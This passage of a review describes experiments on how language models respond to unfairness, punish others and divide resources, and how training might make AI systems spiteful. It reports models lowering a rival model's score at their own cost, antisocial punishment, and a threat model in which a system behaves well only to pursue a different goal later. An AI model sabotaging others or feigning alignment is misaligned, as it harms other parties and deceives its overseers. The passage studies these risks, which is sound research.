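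The damage would be worse if the filter systematically mistook fairness for spite. It would discard the 240 complaints about the sale as well as the 60 spiteful requests. The remaining 300 objections would be a minority, so the ten richest bidders would get the places. The 240 would learn that the system treats complaints about injustice as malice, which would give them good reason to distrust it, and they might prefer to have no such system. The opposite mistake, treating spite as fairness, could deprive ten people of 20 years of life each.

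A system that is unsure of people's motives could look for a response that works whether they object out of fairness or spite. In the clinic's case, it could replace the sale with a lottery, which would address a sincere complaint about fairness and give a spiteful objector nothing. The lottery would also be one of the extra choices the system needs in order to learn, because residents who objected only to the sale should then drop their objection. Those who still object may be spiteful, but they may also be afraid of the treatment or doubt that it will ever reach them, so the system should offer them the trial and the timetable before drawing any conclusion.

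## What tests of language models show about fairness and punishment

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers. The models could pick up human attitudes to fairness, envy and revenge from both. In experiments, most models accept low offers that many people would refuse, but several punish unfairness towards others more readily than people do. This pattern looks more like a learned rule about fairness than envy or spite. However, most of the results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, and a model's answers often change with the wording of the question.

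### Accepting low offers

In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer a responder accepts shows how much they mind having less than the proposer. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the lowest share of $100 they would accept: GPT-4o from November 2024, DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025, and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. All except DeepSeek-V3 accepted less than people did in the same game. GPT-4o would accept $1 in all 100 runs, which implies that α, the Fehr-Schmidt model's measure of aversion to having less than others, is at most about 0.01.

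*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reports a different result for GPT-4o, whose minimum acceptable share averaged 10 percent of the money. The paper also tests reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The minimum for one of these, DeepSeek-R1, was 22 percent, close to the 24 percent expected of a person with the average α of 0.467. For most of the other models, the minimum was 10 percent or less.

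Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated both Fehr-Schmidt parameters for Gemma-7B, a small Google model. They report an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542, so the model's choices seemed to show more aversion to being ahead than to being behind. They call this α much lower than human values, which they put at 0.6 to 1.0, but it almost equals the average α in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis.

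Gemma-7B also accepted almost any positive offer, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of α. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. The small pots, of 2 to 10 units, may have raised the estimate. In a pot of 3, the smallest positive offer is a third of the money, and accepting it shows only that α is no higher than 1. The estimate of β comes from the model's offers, which were close to half the pot. A proposer who feared rejection would make the same offers even if it didn't mind being ahead.

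Models have also been trained on many descriptions of the ultimatum game, so they may repeat its famous result instead of responding to the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested this with twelve models that anyone can download. In one version of the game, a responder who refused received 40 points, so a responder trying to get the most points would refuse any offer below 40 and accept any above it. Only the one model trained to reason set its threshold at 40. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. A refusal by one of these models is therefore weak evidence that it dislikes inequality.

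### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Other experiments make the model a bystander. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model saw one player's proposal for dividing $30 with another player. The model had $10 of its own and could spend some of it to eliminate the proposer's earnings. The other player kept their share either way.

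Zhou and colleagues compared five models with 54 people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average, but more than people when the division was very unfair. DeepSeek-V3 punished most and largely ignored the cost of punishing, while Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished. Llama-3-8B punished often but distinguished less between mild and severe unfairness.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants, each based on the profile of a real one. The simulated participants ran on GPT-3.5 from January 2024, o3-mini from January 2025, DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025. The proposer divided 30 points, with splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10, and punishment cost between 0 and 9 points. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1.

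People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment was closer to all-or-nothing. They tended to accept an equal split, but punished a 16–14 split about as readily as a 20–10 split.

The models' choices look more like retribution, or a learned rule that unfair people should lose their money, than like spite or a dislike of inequality between the two players. A spiteful bystander would also wipe out the earnings of someone who had shared equally, at least when it was free. A bystander who disliked inequality between the players would have no reason to punish a 16–14 split, because that leaves them with 0 and 14 and widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Punishing a 20–10 split would not help either, because the gap stays at 10.

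Liu and colleagues conclude that language models give more weight to emotion than to the cost of punishing. They asked people and language models to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, then used a statistical model to predict who would punish. Cost accounted for 31 percent of the prediction for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the language models. The pleasantness rating accounted for 21 percent for people, 43 percent for o3-mini and 41 percent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 was an exception. Its ratings had little influence, and it punished more when punishment cost more.

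A rating of this kind does not show that a model feels anything. A model may also produce an angry rating because anger fits the punishment it is about to choose. Liu and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation, because models punished more when they had to give ratings than when they did not. But asking for ratings may have drawn attention to the unfairness. The weak effect of price is unsurprising, since points are worth nothing to a model. They were worth little to people either, at a hundredth of a yuan each.

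*Beyond Right and Wrong* (September 2026) suggests that the pattern extends to everyday breaches of social norms. It compares people's and models' predictions of how observers would respond, for example by gossiping, confronting the offender or telling an authority. Several models predicted near-certain enforcement at moderate levels of emotion, whereas people's estimates rose more gradually.

Li and Shirado also compared models as victims and as bystanders. The table shows how often six of the models punished someone who had failed to cooperate, out of 100 trials in each role.

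| Model | Lowest share accepted in the ultimatum game | Punished as the victim | Punished as a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | 79% | 100% |

No model in the table punished more often as a victim than as a bystander. Envy and personal revenge should make a victim punish more, because the victim lost out, but other differences between the two games may have hidden this effect. GPT-4o behaved as if it should defend others but not itself, which may reflect training to be helpful and undemanding. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished as much as or less than the ordinary models they were paired with. The results for DeepSeek and Anthropic were mixed.

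### Dividing things between other people

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems about dividing things between several people, and compared their answers with those of people in a 2007 experiment. The divider was one of the recipients in two of the problems and had no stake in the other eight. Hosseini and Khanna looked for three properties. A division is equal if everyone places the same value on their own share, efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing, and envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. Envy here does not mean pain at having less.

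In one problem, three people value three items as follows, and there are also 5 units of money to give away.

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Leo | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Carla | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Priya gets item 1, Leo item 2 and Carla item 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to Leo makes the division equal, with all three shares worth 45, but Carla would still rather have Priya's item, which she values at 50. Giving the money to Carla instead makes the division envy-free but leaves Leo with only 40. In the experiment, 55 percent of people chose the equal division and 13 percent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 percent, while the other two models never chose it.

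Across the ten problems, models mostly proposed efficient or envy-free divisions and rarely equal ones. In nine of them, an equal division meant that somebody could have had more without anyone else losing, so people who chose equality were levelling down. In one of those nine, about a third of people chose equality, but GPT-4o did so only once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

Some models behaved differently when Hosseini and Khanna gave them a list of divisions to choose from. GPT-4o chose the equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose it too. In one problem, the equal division gave two people shares worth 35 each, when another division would have given them 45 and 40. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B still almost never chose the equal division.

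Hosseini and Khanna report that models tended to hand out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, and made logical errors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have failed to propose equal divisions because they did not find them. Models that are better at mathematics might propose equal divisions more often, even with the same standard of fairness.

### What people expect from a model that acts for them

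Someone who lets a model negotiate for them may not want it to accept $1 out of $100, because anyone who knew it would accept could offer only that. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked whether people would object to a model that refused. A representative sample of 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject various offers. They earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed. Overall, they rated rejection as no less appropriate when a model did it for someone than when a person did it.

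A British sample of 1,153 people rated ways a proposer could divide £10 when the recipient had no say. They considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both language models and people, but rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model made them. The largest difference was about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Americans also found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer gave the responder more than half. Views of offers that are unfair to the responder therefore do not explain that difference.

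### How training could produce spite

An AI system can become spiteful without anyone intending it. In 2023, Macé and colleagues described four ways training could cause this. The simplest is to reward a system for doing better than others. Suppose an agent can take 5 points while its rival gets 7, or take 4 while its rival gets 2. Rewarding agents for their own points encourages the first choice, whereas keeping only the agent with the higher score encourages the second. After many rounds of this selection, the agent may come to value its rival's loss for its own sake.

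Training might also favour spite because spite can help an agent in bargaining. Others may give way to an agent that seems ready to bear heavy losses, and training will then reinforce whatever makes the agent so stubborn.

A system can also learn spite from people. If it imitates people who retaliate when they have nothing to gain, revenge may be the simplest goal that reproduces their behaviour. Human raters could have a similar effect if they favoured vengeful answers. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, so a system that copied them might come to treat every negotiation as a contest.

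Finally, a system may learn a broader rule than its training required. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither betrays the other, so neither carries out the punishment, and training never corrects its severity. If one agent later makes an innocent mistake, the other may punish it forever. Some models' readiness to punish a 16–14 split may be a mild example of such a rule, but the experiments did not trace it to any part of the models' training.

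### Proposed remedies and doubts

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training besides filtering human feedback and scoring agents on their own results:

- Reward agents partly for benefiting others.
- Replace games in which one side can gain only what the other loses with tasks that teach the same skills.
- Remove games like chicken, in which a reputation for recklessness pays.
- Tell people who provide examples for the system how to behave in conflicts.
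- Search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour, and penalise it.

They focus on a system's preferences because agents generally try to keep their goals. An early change to those preferences might therefore last, even if the developers later failed to control the system in other ways.

However, they are not confident that this would work. They expect the changes to matter most when a system ends up with goals its developers did not want, which is also when developers have the least influence over those goals. If the motives a system forms early in training shape its final goals, developers need to predict both which motives will form and what they will turn into. If early motives have no lasting effect, the final goals depend on what training rewards and which goals systems tend to learn. A system might then learn to behave well only because doing so helps it pursue a different goal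 later.

Tests for spite also have to distinguish it from useful punishment. An AI system that never punished cheating would encourage it, so a system that makes someone worse off is not necessarily spiteful. Macé and colleagues say researchers need a clearer idea of what would count as strong evidence. They think attempts to reduce spite are only moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

### Testing models for spite itself

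Few experiments test models for spite directly. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing so with eight models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for another model, 4 for itself and 2 for the other, or either of two options that were worse for both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose 4 and 2, giving up one point to reduce the other model's score by five. This is the same rate as in the experiment on AI users' bonuses.

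A person with the average α and β would not do this, because their utility would be about 4.1 (5 − 0.467 × 2) from the first option and about 3.3 (4 − 0.331 × 2) from the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said its choice benefited both models while giving itself a reasonable advantage.

Llama 4 Maverick went further in another version of the test, where the options gave it and the other model, respectively, 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. It moved towards options that greatly reduced the other model's score, even when it lost points itself. Inequality aversion cannot explain a choice of either of the last two options, because they increase the chooser's lead at its own expense.

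Spite could explain why the model lowered the other score, but so could trying to win. The instructions described a 100-point evaluation and told the model whether it was ahead or behind, so it may have inferred that only the ranking mattered. In that case, lowering the other score was strategic sabotage. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about envy, and average ratings on one ranged from 4.7 to 6.7 out of 7. But the researchers acknowledge that models may describe emotions they do not have.

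A pure money-burning test would remove the contest. Researchers could tell a model that nobody would gain from burning, as Niszczota and Grützner told their participants, and that its rank did not matter. They could then vary whether the target was richer or poorer. No published study seems to have given a language model this choice.

Two experiments from 2026 provide indirect evidence. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another. They punished high contributors more than low ones, a pattern called antisocial punishment. Revenge may explain this in people, but the models' punishments had almost no relation to those they had received in the previous round. Spite remains a possible explanation, but the models may also have misunderstood what punishment was for. The option to punish slightly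 lowered the models' final contributions, whereas it raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiment on which the study was based.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested eighteen models for favouritism towards their own group. The models mostly copied the norms they saw others follow, and their behaviour did not come from a lasting attachment to a group. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in these experiments, copied generosity towards the other group but not favouritism towards its own. This is some evidence against hostility to outsiders, but the researchers gave the three Claude models only a short test, and the other fifteen models came from a single company.

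### Whether games predict what models do

Li and Shirado point out that people's choices in economic games correlate with helpful and antisocial behaviour outside the laboratory. None of these experiments checked whether the same is true of models. A model's choices may not carry over to a slightly different version of the same game. Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of two options reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues replaced open questions with multiple choice, the answers changed significantly in 55 percent of their comparisons. Assigning the model a gender, age or occupation changed the lowest offer it would accept in about half of the comparisons.

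Tests that use practical tasks could matter more than games. A model working as an agent has instructions from a user, may work for hours, and can affect other people's files or money. It may also be less likely to recognise a famous experiment. Researchers could give two agents separate jobs and let one use part of its budget to spoil the other's work, with no possible benefit to its own. If it did this more often when the other agent was succeeding than when it was struggling, envy would be a plausible explanation. If it did so equally often in both cases, spite would be more likely, provided the researchers had first ruled out a mistake.
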